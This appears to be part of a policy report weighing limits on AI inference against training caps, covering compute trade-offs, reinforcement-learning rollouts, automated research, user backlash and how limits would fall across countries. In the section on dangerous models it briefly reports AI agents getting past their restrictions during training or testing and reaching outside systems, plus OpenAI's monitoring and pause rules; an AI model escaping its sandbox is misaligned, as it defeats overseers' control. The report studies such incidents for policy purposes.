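Inference limits take away services that people already use, so a government that has a training cap needs a specific reason to restrict inference as well. Advocates can give four reasons. Developers can use extra inference to make up for less training, to produce training data and to do AI research, and some existing models may be dangerous to run at all. The reasons about training data and AI research mainly concern what developers do with their models, so a rule based on them could leave customers' use alone.

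### Inference in place of training

A model can often solve a problem beyond its usual ability if it tries many times and software keeps an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a programming problem once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of solving it in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. Better training would raise the chance of success on each attempt, so the developer can spend compute either once, in training, or on repeated attempts every time someone asks.

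Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the exchange rate for several such techniques:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference per answer | Reduction in training |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with a chain of reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

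They had seen the last of these exchanges only in programming and formal mathematics. The exchange also has limits. In the board game Hex, weak programs could make up for a tenfold cut in training by searching about 40 times as much per move, but once programs played almost perfectly, more of one could no longer make up for less of the other.

These estimates predate reasoning models, which Ruiloba Portilla examined in August 2026. He found diminishing returns in every half-year of releases. Later models could usually use more tokens before their scores peaked, but he found no consistent trend in how much each token added. He concludes that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or roughly 25 times as much.

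His own token counts (1.6 million against 111,300) differ by a factor of only 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, and even that overstates the extra computation, because smaller models do less work per token. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, the computation for a single use grows with the square root of the training computation. A model with a tenth of the training would then need about a third as much computation per token:

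14.4 ÷ √10 ≈ 4.6

The saving per token may be smaller in current designs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training computation as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, and at that ratio inference computation would have to rise about tenfold. So replacing a tenfold increase in training may take roughly five to ten times the inference computation, not the published 25. The comparison rests on one score on one benchmark, and the training figures for many models are estimates. But if it is right, the case for limiting inference is stronger, because less of it is needed to replace training.

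In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. That would take it from the MIRI draft's training cap to Aguirre's. Ruiloba Portilla thinks that diminishing returns make such a jump less likely, but he did not test repeated attempts with a check, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest gains. Repetition also fails when each attempt has no chance of success, as may be the case for the Erdős problems that Astra never solved.

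A government could account for the substitution of inference for training by lowering the training cap. If it wanted to prevent anything as capable as a 10^26 FLOP model, and extra inference could replace a hundredfold increase in training, it would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. The lower cap would block more new models, but people could keep using existing models as they do now. However, they could also improve those models' answers with more inference, which the lower cap would not prevent.

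Limiting total inference would be a poor way to stop large amounts of computation from being spent on a few tasks, which is the concern here. Villalobos and Atkinson expect companies to serve economical versions of their models to the public and keep the strongest, most inference-heavy versions for themselves or a small number of customers. A 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes about 10^14 FLOP. An answer using 100,000 times as much inference would take 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at 20% of its peak speed could perform in 14 hours. If a 30% cut in total inference raised prices, whoever valued that answer most would still buy it, while ordinary users would give up theirs. Aguirre's speed limit would not prevent it either, since one H100 runs far below 10^20 FLOP/s.

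Limiting the computation for each task would be more effective. A ceiling of 10^17 FLOP would leave nearly all chat untouched but rule out the 14-hour answer, the coding agent's task in the earlier example, which takes about 10^18 FLOP, and every serious attempt at an Erdős problem. The ceiling would have to cover customers as well as developers, because customers can buy the same extra inference, and regulators would have to stop people from splitting one large task into many small ones. Counting the inference towards the training cap would not help, since nobody has to train on the answers.

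### Inference as part of training

Developers now do a lot of inference before a model is finished. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are called rollouts, and producing them is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) explains that developers must keep generating new rollouts because the model changes with every update. Developers use the same software to generate rollouts as they use to serve customers.

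Generating rollouts often takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) used 20 servers to generate rollouts for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and eight to adjust the parameters, and those eight spent 75% of their time waiting. In the main stage of reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generating rollouts took 81% of the time for the smaller of two models and 87% for the larger. In a shorter first stage, though, adjusting the larger model's parameters took longer than generating rollouts.

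The share of operations is lower than the share of time, because chips write text inefficiently. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If the developer trains once on every token:

share of operations spent on rollouts = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, rollouts' share of the computation in this stage rises to 10 ÷ (10 + 3), or 77%. A training cap that ignored rollouts could therefore miss anywhere from a quarter to most of that computation.

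The uncounted part can matter a lot, because reinforcement learning improves reasoning with little computation. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science, with o1, which scored 77%. It guesses that o1 is GPT-4o plus reasoning training that took less than 10% of the original pre-training computation. Some of the gain came from o1's longer answers rather than from the training itself.

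Existing rules differ on whether to count such inference. According to Epoch AI, the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model), while the revoked American order did not. The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, so rollouts would presumably count. It is less clear whether text written beforehand by another model would count, because the draft mentions data generation only in a list of development methods.

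That gap could be large. Microsoft had GPT-4o write much of the training text for its phi-4 model, and Epoch AI, which calls this a relatively extreme case, puts the cost at about 25% of the pre-training budget. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and rules typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the computing budget.

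Developers might also repeat the process. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer improves a model's answers with extra inference, trains a new model to give equally good answers without it, and then starts again from the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Two copies of the program played 25,000 games against each other, searching through many possible moves before each turn. The developers then trained the program to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle with the improved program.

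After 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The finished program was still rated 3,055 without any search, so training had made much of the benefit of extra inference lasting. Ord thinks it is far from clear that the same cycle of search and training would work for language models, whose answers are often harder to score than a game of Go. Ruiloba Portilla finds that cheaper inference has made the cycle more affordable, but he cannot tell from his data whether companies are using it.

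Counting this inference towards the training cap would solve most of the problem, provided the count covered all rounds together. Ord estimates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds. If each took 10^22 FLOP, every round would be within the MIRI draft's limits, but the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP. The draft lists "iterative self-play" as a form of training run, which suggests that its limits apply to the total.

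A count may still come too late to give much warning. Ord points out that the AI Act requires oversight only once a developer places a model on the EU market. A company could use extra inference to train a much stronger model and use it internally without telling anyone. Closing that gap would require a rule that companies report internal models, rather than a limit on inference.

### When customers' conversations become training data

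The distinction between a customer's inference and a developer's is less clear when the developer trains on its customers' conversations. A chatbot's answer serves a customer when it is written, but the developer can decide months later to train on it. The example company in Larsen and Dean's reallocation proposal trains on a tenth of its customer work.

Regulators could count a conversation towards the cap when it enters the training data. If the model being trained is the same size as the one that generated the text, counting it adds only a third to the computation for training on that text, which a developer could plan for.

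Conversations that the developer examined and rejected are harder to deal with. Suppose the company with the example cluster uses its customers' ratings to select the best 1% of one day's conversations, or 86 billion tokens out of 8.6 trillion. The selected text took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP to write, but the whole day's text took 1.7 × 10^24. If regulators counted all of it, one day of ordinary service would exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling for an entire training run. If they counted only the selected text, the company would benefit from a huge search for good answers, checked by its customers, but only 1% of the computation would count.

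A government could avoid the problem by forbidding developers to train on customers' conversations, or by limiting how many tokens from them developers can train on each year. Customers would lose any improvements the excluded data would have brought, but they could use existing models as much as before.

A developer can also buy answers from a rival's model and train on them. Microsoft used another company's model, GPT-4o, to produce training data for phi-4. The rule would therefore have to apply to whoever trains the new model, regardless of who generated the data or paid for it. The MIRI draft would already require developers to disclose their training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP. If inspectors can trace where the data came from, the use of inference to produce training data is no reason to limit customers' use in general.

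### Inference that does AI research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that these tasks include work that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

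Automated research could weaken a training cap by making each FLOP of training more productive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold every year. If the cap stays fixed:

effective size of the cap after t years = original cap × 3^t

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then allow a model as capable as today's 10^25 FLOP models after 2.1 years. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, the computation required would fall ninefold a year, and reaching that capability under the cap would take about one year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind current language models, which by one estimate reduced the computation needed for training 7.2-fold on its own.

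Counting data-generating inference towards the cap would miss almost all research done by AI, because that research produces ideas and code, and nobody needs to train on the text in which a model worked them out. Testing the ideas does involve training, but the experiments can be small. The MIRI draft would not monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, so research agents could test many new methods without approaching the cap. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the research itself, whoever does it, as well as limit the computation for it.

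Automated research is a strong reason to limit a developer's own inference. But a limit on the company's total inference could reduce its service to customers and leave the research untouched. A company that uses 40% of its inference for research agents and 60% for customers could absorb a 30% cut by halving its service to customers, and it might do so if it expected the research to put it ahead of its rivals. A cap on computation for capabilities R&D, as in Larsen and Dean's proposal, would slow the research without reducing service to customers.

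One objection to limiting only the developer's own use is that rivals, universities and start-ups can pay to use the same models for AI research. The cap could also cover larger outside projects, but someone would have to find out what each customer was doing. Restricting every customer's inference would slow these projects too, but it would also affect the much larger number of people who are not doing AI research.

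It is uncertain how much faster research would go with more inference. If people still choose the questions and check the results, their work may become the bottleneck, as it has in software development. The case for limiting a developer's own inference becomes stronger as AI systems need less human direction.

### Models that are already dangerous to run

If a dangerous model already exists, a training cap does nothing about it, so Scher and colleagues would then control inference as well. They expect inference controls to be more invasive, because verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence.

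A year later, OpenAI restricted how it ran one of its own models. On 7 August 2026, it determined that the model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Until then, OpenAI had required automated monitoring when its most capable models used tools, such as web browsers, in reinforcement learning and evaluations. It now extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra used tools. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff must then pause the training run or evaluation unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

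OpenAI went further in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. These measures followed several 2026 incidents in which AI agents got past their restrictions during training or testing and reached outside computer systems.

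OpenAI's pause applied to particular models used in a particular way, and weaker models could keep running. A limit on the total amount of inference would be much less precise. The example cluster can run two million copies of a model at once at 50 tokens a second each, and a 30% cut would leave 1.4 million. If the model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, a single copy may be enough. The number of copies does matter for some dangers, such as large groups of agents working together, and Ord calls it a key parameter for the immediate impact of a new model. But a government would have to cut inference by far more than 30% to reduce those dangers substantially.

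This reason also applies to customers, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack is dangerous whoever runs it. Restricting only the developer's own use would not stop customers from misusing the model. Counting inference towards a training cap would not help either, because the model is dangerous without further training. Governments could instead withdraw the model, take away its tools or require monitoring. Customers would then lose some of what that model could do for them but keep full access to other models.

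OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference being monitored. If the company's chips were already fully used and it could not get more, it could serve only about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of the monitored model's previous traffic, which would affect that model's users in the same way as a supply cut of about 17%.

All of these measures work only if a company controls the model. If a developer had published the parameters of a dangerous model, nobody could withdraw it or make every user accept monitoring, and anyone with enough chips could run it. Governments would have to control the chips instead, possibly including clusters too small to be inspected under the MIRI draft. The draft would require chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot verify their use. If a government applied the same rule to dangerous inference, it would have a reason to restrict everyone's use, including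 translation and medical advice, until inspectors could tell harmless work from dangerous work.

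## Would people resist an inference limit more than a training cap?

Even a government with good reasons for an inference limit could keep it only if enough people tolerated it. Supporters of training caps expect an inference limit to meet more resistance than a training cap. They argue that people mind losing something more than never gaining it, that many people would lose something and know it, and that AI companies earn their money from the use of their models.

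### Losses and missed gains

Loss aversion, the idea that people mind losses more than equal gains, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a well-known test published in 1990, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. Other students could choose between a mug and a sum of money. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but the median owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices between gambles that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

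Someone who uses an AI model every day is like the student who already owns the mug. With Tversky and Kahneman's number, the cost that people feel under a limit is:

felt cost = missed gain above today's level + 2.25 × drop below today's level

In the earlier invented example of a training cap and a 30% inference cut, where people's use of AI starts at 100 units a year, the felt cost each year is then:

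| Year | Training cap | Inference limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 68 |
| 2 | 33 | 63 |
| 3 | 83 | 86 |
| 4 | 159 | 139 |

Loss aversion makes a difference only in the first two years, because after that even users under the inference limit are better off than they were at the start. But a new law is easiest to repeal in those years. The table probably also overstates how much loss people would feel under the training cap, since nobody can see what a model that was never trained would have done for them.

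Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is this general. Gal and Rucker argued in 2018 that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. Results from experiments with mugs and small gambles also may not apply to public policy.

Many people could lose something under an inference limit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and OpenAI had 1.2 billion in September 2026. A person whose chatbot refuses to answer notices the loss at once.

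Companies would have their own reason to object, because inference brings in revenue, while training is a cost they hope to recover later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026.

But even if many people lose out, they may not resist strongly. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If he is right, a few AI companies fighting a training cap could be more effective than a billion people who each lose a few answers a day. Several companies have already withdrawn a model or restricted its use, and the reactions give some idea of who objects in practice.

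### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison noted that there was no transition period. A Reddit post that called the change a "bait-and-switch" received 10,000 upvotes. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and raised their limits on GPT-5's reasoning. He admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

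Only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users protested publicly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counted 61,846 original posts in all languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The larger count is roughly one account for every 110,000 people who used ChatGPT each week when the protest began. Neither count includes people who complained only on other sites or cancelled without saying anything.

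About 27% of the posts that Lai read expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% concerned work that depended on it. Attachment to one model's personality is a poor guide to how people would react to an inference limit, which could leave the model in place and reduce how often they can use it. The complaints about work and choice are more relevant. About half of the posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed" (16 of 31) also claimed a right to choose or to have a say, compared with about 15% of the other posts. With so few posts the difference is only suggestive, but it fits the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people resist more when they think someone is taking away a freedom. A legal limit on use could easily give them that impression.

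OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026. Wu found more posts around this date than at any other time in the eight months, yet OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice and said that it had improved the personality of its newer models in response to the earlier complaints. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. (If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, the number would be several times higher.)

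So a small group got its way in August but failed in February, even though it protested more the second time. The notice and the improved replacements may have kept other users from joining in. OpenAI could also easily reverse its first decision because it had the model and the chips. Under a binding limit on total inference, a company could not give protesters their old service back without taking computation from someone else.

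### Anthropic's weekly limits

Anthropic's usage limits are a closer parallel, because the company rationed a service without withdrawing it. On 28 July 2025, it announced weekly limits for subscribers, starting a month later. It estimated that the limits would apply to less than 5% of subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage.

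According to VentureBeat, many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing heavy users for the behaviour of a few, while other customers accepted that the company had little choice. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in October that, after the limits took effect, some professionals estimated they had lost half to two-thirds of their previous capacity. Anthropic replied that it was reviewing the complaints.

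Anthropic kept the weekly limits. In March 2026, it added the tighter limits for weekday mornings, and one of its staff expected about 7% of users to reach a limit they would not have reached before, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026). The company's revenue more than tripled around the same time, so the complaints did not stop its growth.

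The people who objected were mainly heavy users, and the great majority of customers had little reason to join them. Some of these other customers may even have benefited, because heavy use of agents can make the service less available to everyone else (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026).

A government could copy this approach. In the earlier example of a 30% cut, equal quotas put the whole loss on the agent users, who were 0.2% of customers. Opposition would then come from a small group, but it would include software companies with money and a lot at stake, the opponents Olson would expect to organise best. Rationing by price would give many more people a reason to complain.

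Anthropic's customers could also buy more usage at standard rates or switch to a competitor. Some might have resisted more without those options.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments rarely take a model away from people who already use it, but the United States did so in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the American government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

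According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government and trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got the model back on 1 July. Anthropic thanked them for bearing with the disruption but did not say how many had complained.

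The suspension of Fable 5 does not show that people accept such suspensions calmly. Customers had had access to the model for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models remained available. For most people, the suspension was closer to a delayed release than to the loss of a service. A limit that reduced the use of every model would affect work that people had organised around AI for years.

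### Limits that people are slow to notice

A company can also save computation in ways that customers may not notice at first. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic temporarily reduced its coding agent's reasoning effort. The company mentioned the change in its list of updates and, according to an executive, in a pop-up message, but many users thought it had not announced the change.

Heavy users found out within weeks. Nolan describes an analysis, apparently by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, which found that the agent was reading less before editing code and making more mistakes, and called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic defended the change at first, then reversed it, and on 23 April reset every subscriber's usage limits.

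Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, lists two changes besides the lower effort that made the agent worse. From 26 March, a bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning in the middle of a session. For four days in April, an instruction also limited its replies between tool uses to 25 words. Because of these other changes, nobody can say how many people would have complained about the lower effort alone.

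Much of the anger was about honesty. Customers said Anthropic had denied a real problem for weeks, and many suspected it of making its models worse to save computation, which the company denied. A government that relied on providers to shorten answers secretly would risk the same anger. Light users might never notice, but developers measure their tools' performance, and once they published the results, the government would have to defend the secrecy as well as the limit.

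### Opposition to training caps

A training cap may fail even if it does not affect users. President Trump has argued against slowing AI development because he fears it would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and the Chinese government have also opposed limits on training.

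None of these opponents needs support from users who have lost a service. A president who wants to stay ahead of China has a reason to reject either kind of limit. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips under either, since its customers use them for both training and inference. A few opponents as powerful as these could stop a training cap that most of the public supported.

This weakens the claim that sparing existing users makes a limit politically feasible, but not the claim that an inference limit would meet more resistance than a training cap. Most people who oppose a training cap would presumably oppose a binding inference limit too, and some users who lost service would join them.

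### What the polls asked

In an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll from the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. About 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

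Similarly, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% of respondents to an earlier survey, from 2025, wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress.

These questions are about development, so they fit a training cap much better than an inference limit. They also did not ask people to give up anything they already had. The American pollster David Byler thinks this matters a great deal. He said of another survey, from April 2025, that most people do not work in AI, so "you don't lose anything by regulating AI" (Mountain Media News, *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*). If he is right about their reasons, some of these people would not support a rule that cut their own use of AI.

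But people who use AI can still want the government to restrain it. The Los Angeles Times quotes Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests. She is frustrated that President Trump opposes regulation, and she worries about AI's effects on children. We don't know whether she would accept a limit on her own use if she thought it would protect them. A survey could compare support for the two policies by asking half of its respondents about a ban on training more powerful models and the other half about a monthly limit on their own use. Without such a comparison, the polls show that slower development is popular, but not how much support an inference limit would lose.

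### Data centres and the power grid

Some restrictions on inference already have public support, although their supporters may not think of them as such. Data centres became a prominent issue in major American races before the 2026 midterm elections, and local opponents have blocked some data centres. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals. A long pause could indirectly limit inference.

Loss aversion may help explain why such measures meet less resistance from users. Blocking a data centre withholds service they would have had later, much as a training cap withholds better models, but it takes away nothing they already have. A company that wants to build one, however, is asking the neighbours to accept a loss, because the data centre would change their surroundings.

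The missing service can still be large. A data centre the size of the example cluster, with 100,000 H100s, could give each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users about seven 1,000-token answers a day. If protesters blocked it, hardly any of those users would know, and the company might build it somewhere else.

When users eventually notice the shortage, they may blame the AI company instead of the limit. Nolan lists constraints on building data centres among the problems that AI companies faced in April 2026. But when Anthropic's customers met outages and tighter limits, they blamed Anthropic. OpenAI's head of revenue also blamed Anthropic, claiming in an internal memo that it had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computation.

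So people do not seem to resist every measure that restricts inference. They object most when they notice that a service has got worse and can trace this to somebody's decision. A government that wanted to avoid blame could therefore rely on local opposition and grid delays to restrict inference. That would be a poor way to make AI safer, because companies that ran short of chips could keep training new models while customers waited. Public support might also fade if people connected higher prices with data centres not being built.

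### Who profits when customers keep their service

Rules that leave customers' use of AI alone also protect the companies that sell it. If a training cap applied to every developer, each would save the cost of its largest training runs without fearing that a rival would train a better model, and it could keep charging for its existing models. The reallocation proposal would go further by moving computation from research to paying customers. A sceptic could fairly suspect that developers would support such rules for the revenue.

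A training cap would benefit some developers more than others. The companies with the best models could keep their lead if the cap were low enough to stop others from training anything as good, while a higher cap would let competitors catch up. In either case, investors who had paid for a share in much more powerful future models would lose money.

Advocates of training caps can reply that the benefit to companies makes agreement easier. Inspectors need a developer's cooperation to find out what its chips are doing, and the developer is more likely to cooperate if the rule doesn't reduce its income. Some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. If the cap reduces the danger, it may not matter much that companies also profit from it.

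The drawback is that the companies would stay rich, and could spend the money on lobbying to end the cap early or save it for much larger training runs once the cap expired. A government could reduce that risk by taxing the savings, but would then lose some of the companies' goodwill.

An inference limit might not hurt developers as much as the argument about revenue assumes:

revenue = price per token × tokens sold

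If a limit cut a company's sales by 30%, it could keep the same revenue by raising its average price 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). In the earlier example, the price had to triple before demand fell to the new supply, so revenue would more than double. Developers that received their allowances for free might therefore prefer the limit, even though their customers would pay more for less inference. If the government sold the allowances instead, developers would have a reason to join their customers in opposing the limit.

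## Which countries would carry most of the burden?

A training cap directly restricts the few countries whose companies train frontier models. In a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's data, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used for such training. A cap as low as the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP would also restrict some other countries, including France and the United Arab Emirates, where developers have trained models with more computation than that, but most countries have no training runs that it would stop.

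An inference limit affects every country where people use AI, and the limit can come from a foreign government. If the American government limited OpenAI's inference, clinicians at Penda's clinics in Nairobi could lose AI Consult without their own government having any say.

### Where the chips are and where the users are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to yearly figures from the same research cited in an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

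The users are much more spread out. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who have used a generative AI product in a given period:

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North (mostly richer countries) | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South (mostly poorer countries) | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |

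The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and the later regional figures come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). IT-Online gives the latest world figure and South Africa's 23.1%. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1%, while the United States ranks 21st with 31.3%, although it has most of the chips. Some of the least developed countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia are below 10%.

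Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, base the estimates on anonymised data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for each country's access to devices. They cover 147 economies and find that use rises strongly with GDP. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the figures for Russia, Iran and parts of China are less certain. The measure counts people rather than tokens, so a programmer who runs agents all day counts the same as someone who asked one question.

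The regional averages imply that about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in the Global North. The Global South's share of all AI users is then:

(0.8 × 15.4) ÷ 17.8 ≈ 69%

A limit that cut every user's AI use by the same amount would affect more than twice as many people in poorer countries as in richer ones, even though people in poorer countries are less likely to use AI.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent it from anywhere. The study covers the machines and not their customers. If national allowances counted the chips on a country's territory, or those its companies own, the United States would hold most of the world's inference, and foreign users would depend on what American companies chose to sell them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, add that hosting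 an activity or the company's headquarters does not by itself give a government control.

Kenya would get a meaningful allowance of its own only if governments counted the inference that each country's residents use. Providers would then have to know where every user lives. People in a country that had used up its allowance could use a VPN to appear to be somewhere else.

### Ways to share a fixed supply

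Suppose that country A uses 80 units of inference a year and its demand grows by 20% a year. Country B uses 10 units and its demand doubles every year. An agreement then freezes total use at 90 units and divides it by grandfathering, which means in proportion to past use. After two years:

A wants 80 × 1.2² = 115 units, gets 80 and goes without 31%

B wants 10 × 2² = 40 units, gets 10 and goes without 75%

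Neither country loses anything it already had, which makes grandfathering the easiest rule to agree on. The burden falls on whichever country's demand is growing fastest, which need not be a poor country. In Microsoft's figures, the proportion of people using AI grew by 20% in the Global North and 18% in the Global South between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and the countries that moved most in the latest quarter were South Korea, Thailand and Japan. If governments had frozen the number of users in each region in early 2025, both regions would have lost about the same fraction of their later users, but the Global South would have stayed at roughly half the North's rate.

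An equal share per person gives a very different result. If A has 100 million people and B has 200 million, A is entitled to 30 units and B to 60. B cannot use 60 units at first, so assume that it hands back whatever it does not need:

| Year | A wants | B wants | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 96 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| 2 | 115 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 138 | 80 | 30 | 60 |

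Country A uses 80 units at the start and loses none of them on the first day. After two years it has 38% less, although its people want much more, and after three years it has only 30 units. If country B could sell its spare share instead of returning it, A would have to pay B for 50 of its 80 units from the start.

If today's use were shared equally, Microsoft's figures imply that each country would be at the world average of 17.8%, assuming every user consumes the same amount. Use would fall by 43% in the United States and by 75% in the United Arab Emirates, while use in the Global South could rise by 16%. American users probably consume more than the average, so their actual cut would be larger. An American government would be very unlikely to accept this, and a worldwide limit could not work without the United States, which has most of the chips.

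Governments could instead auction the supply. In the earlier example, a 30% cut tripled the price, so a $20 monthly subscription would rise to $60, or $720 a year. That is under 1% of GDP per person in the United States and roughly a third of it in Kenya. Penda could still afford AI if its cost per patient rose from four cents to twelve, but many students and small traders would stop subscribing. Dividing the auction's revenue equally among the world's people would compensate them, since anyone who used less than the average would receive more than they paid.

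Dividing allowances by need is the most appealing approach for medicine and education, but also the hardest to apply. The countries with the fewest doctors are often the least able to use an allowance. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity and computing needed to use AI. Somebody would also have to judge each government's estimate of its own needs. International drug control relies on such estimates, and it has left poor countries short of medical opioids.

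A limit that rises over time makes a compromise possible. If the total grew by 15 units a year and B received all of the growth, B would have the 40 units it wants after two years and A would still have its 80. A would go without 31%, as it would under the freeze. However, the limit would be looser, allowing a third more inference in the world after two years.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set national ceilings on AI chips. The rule put no limit on the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most of the remaining countries had a ceiling through 2027 equal to about 50,000 H100s (790 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed).

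A government could double its ceiling by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count towards it, and approved companies could exceed it as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries.

The ceiling was the same for every country in the middle group, regardless of past use, population or need. India could have bought at most one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Malta one for every 11.

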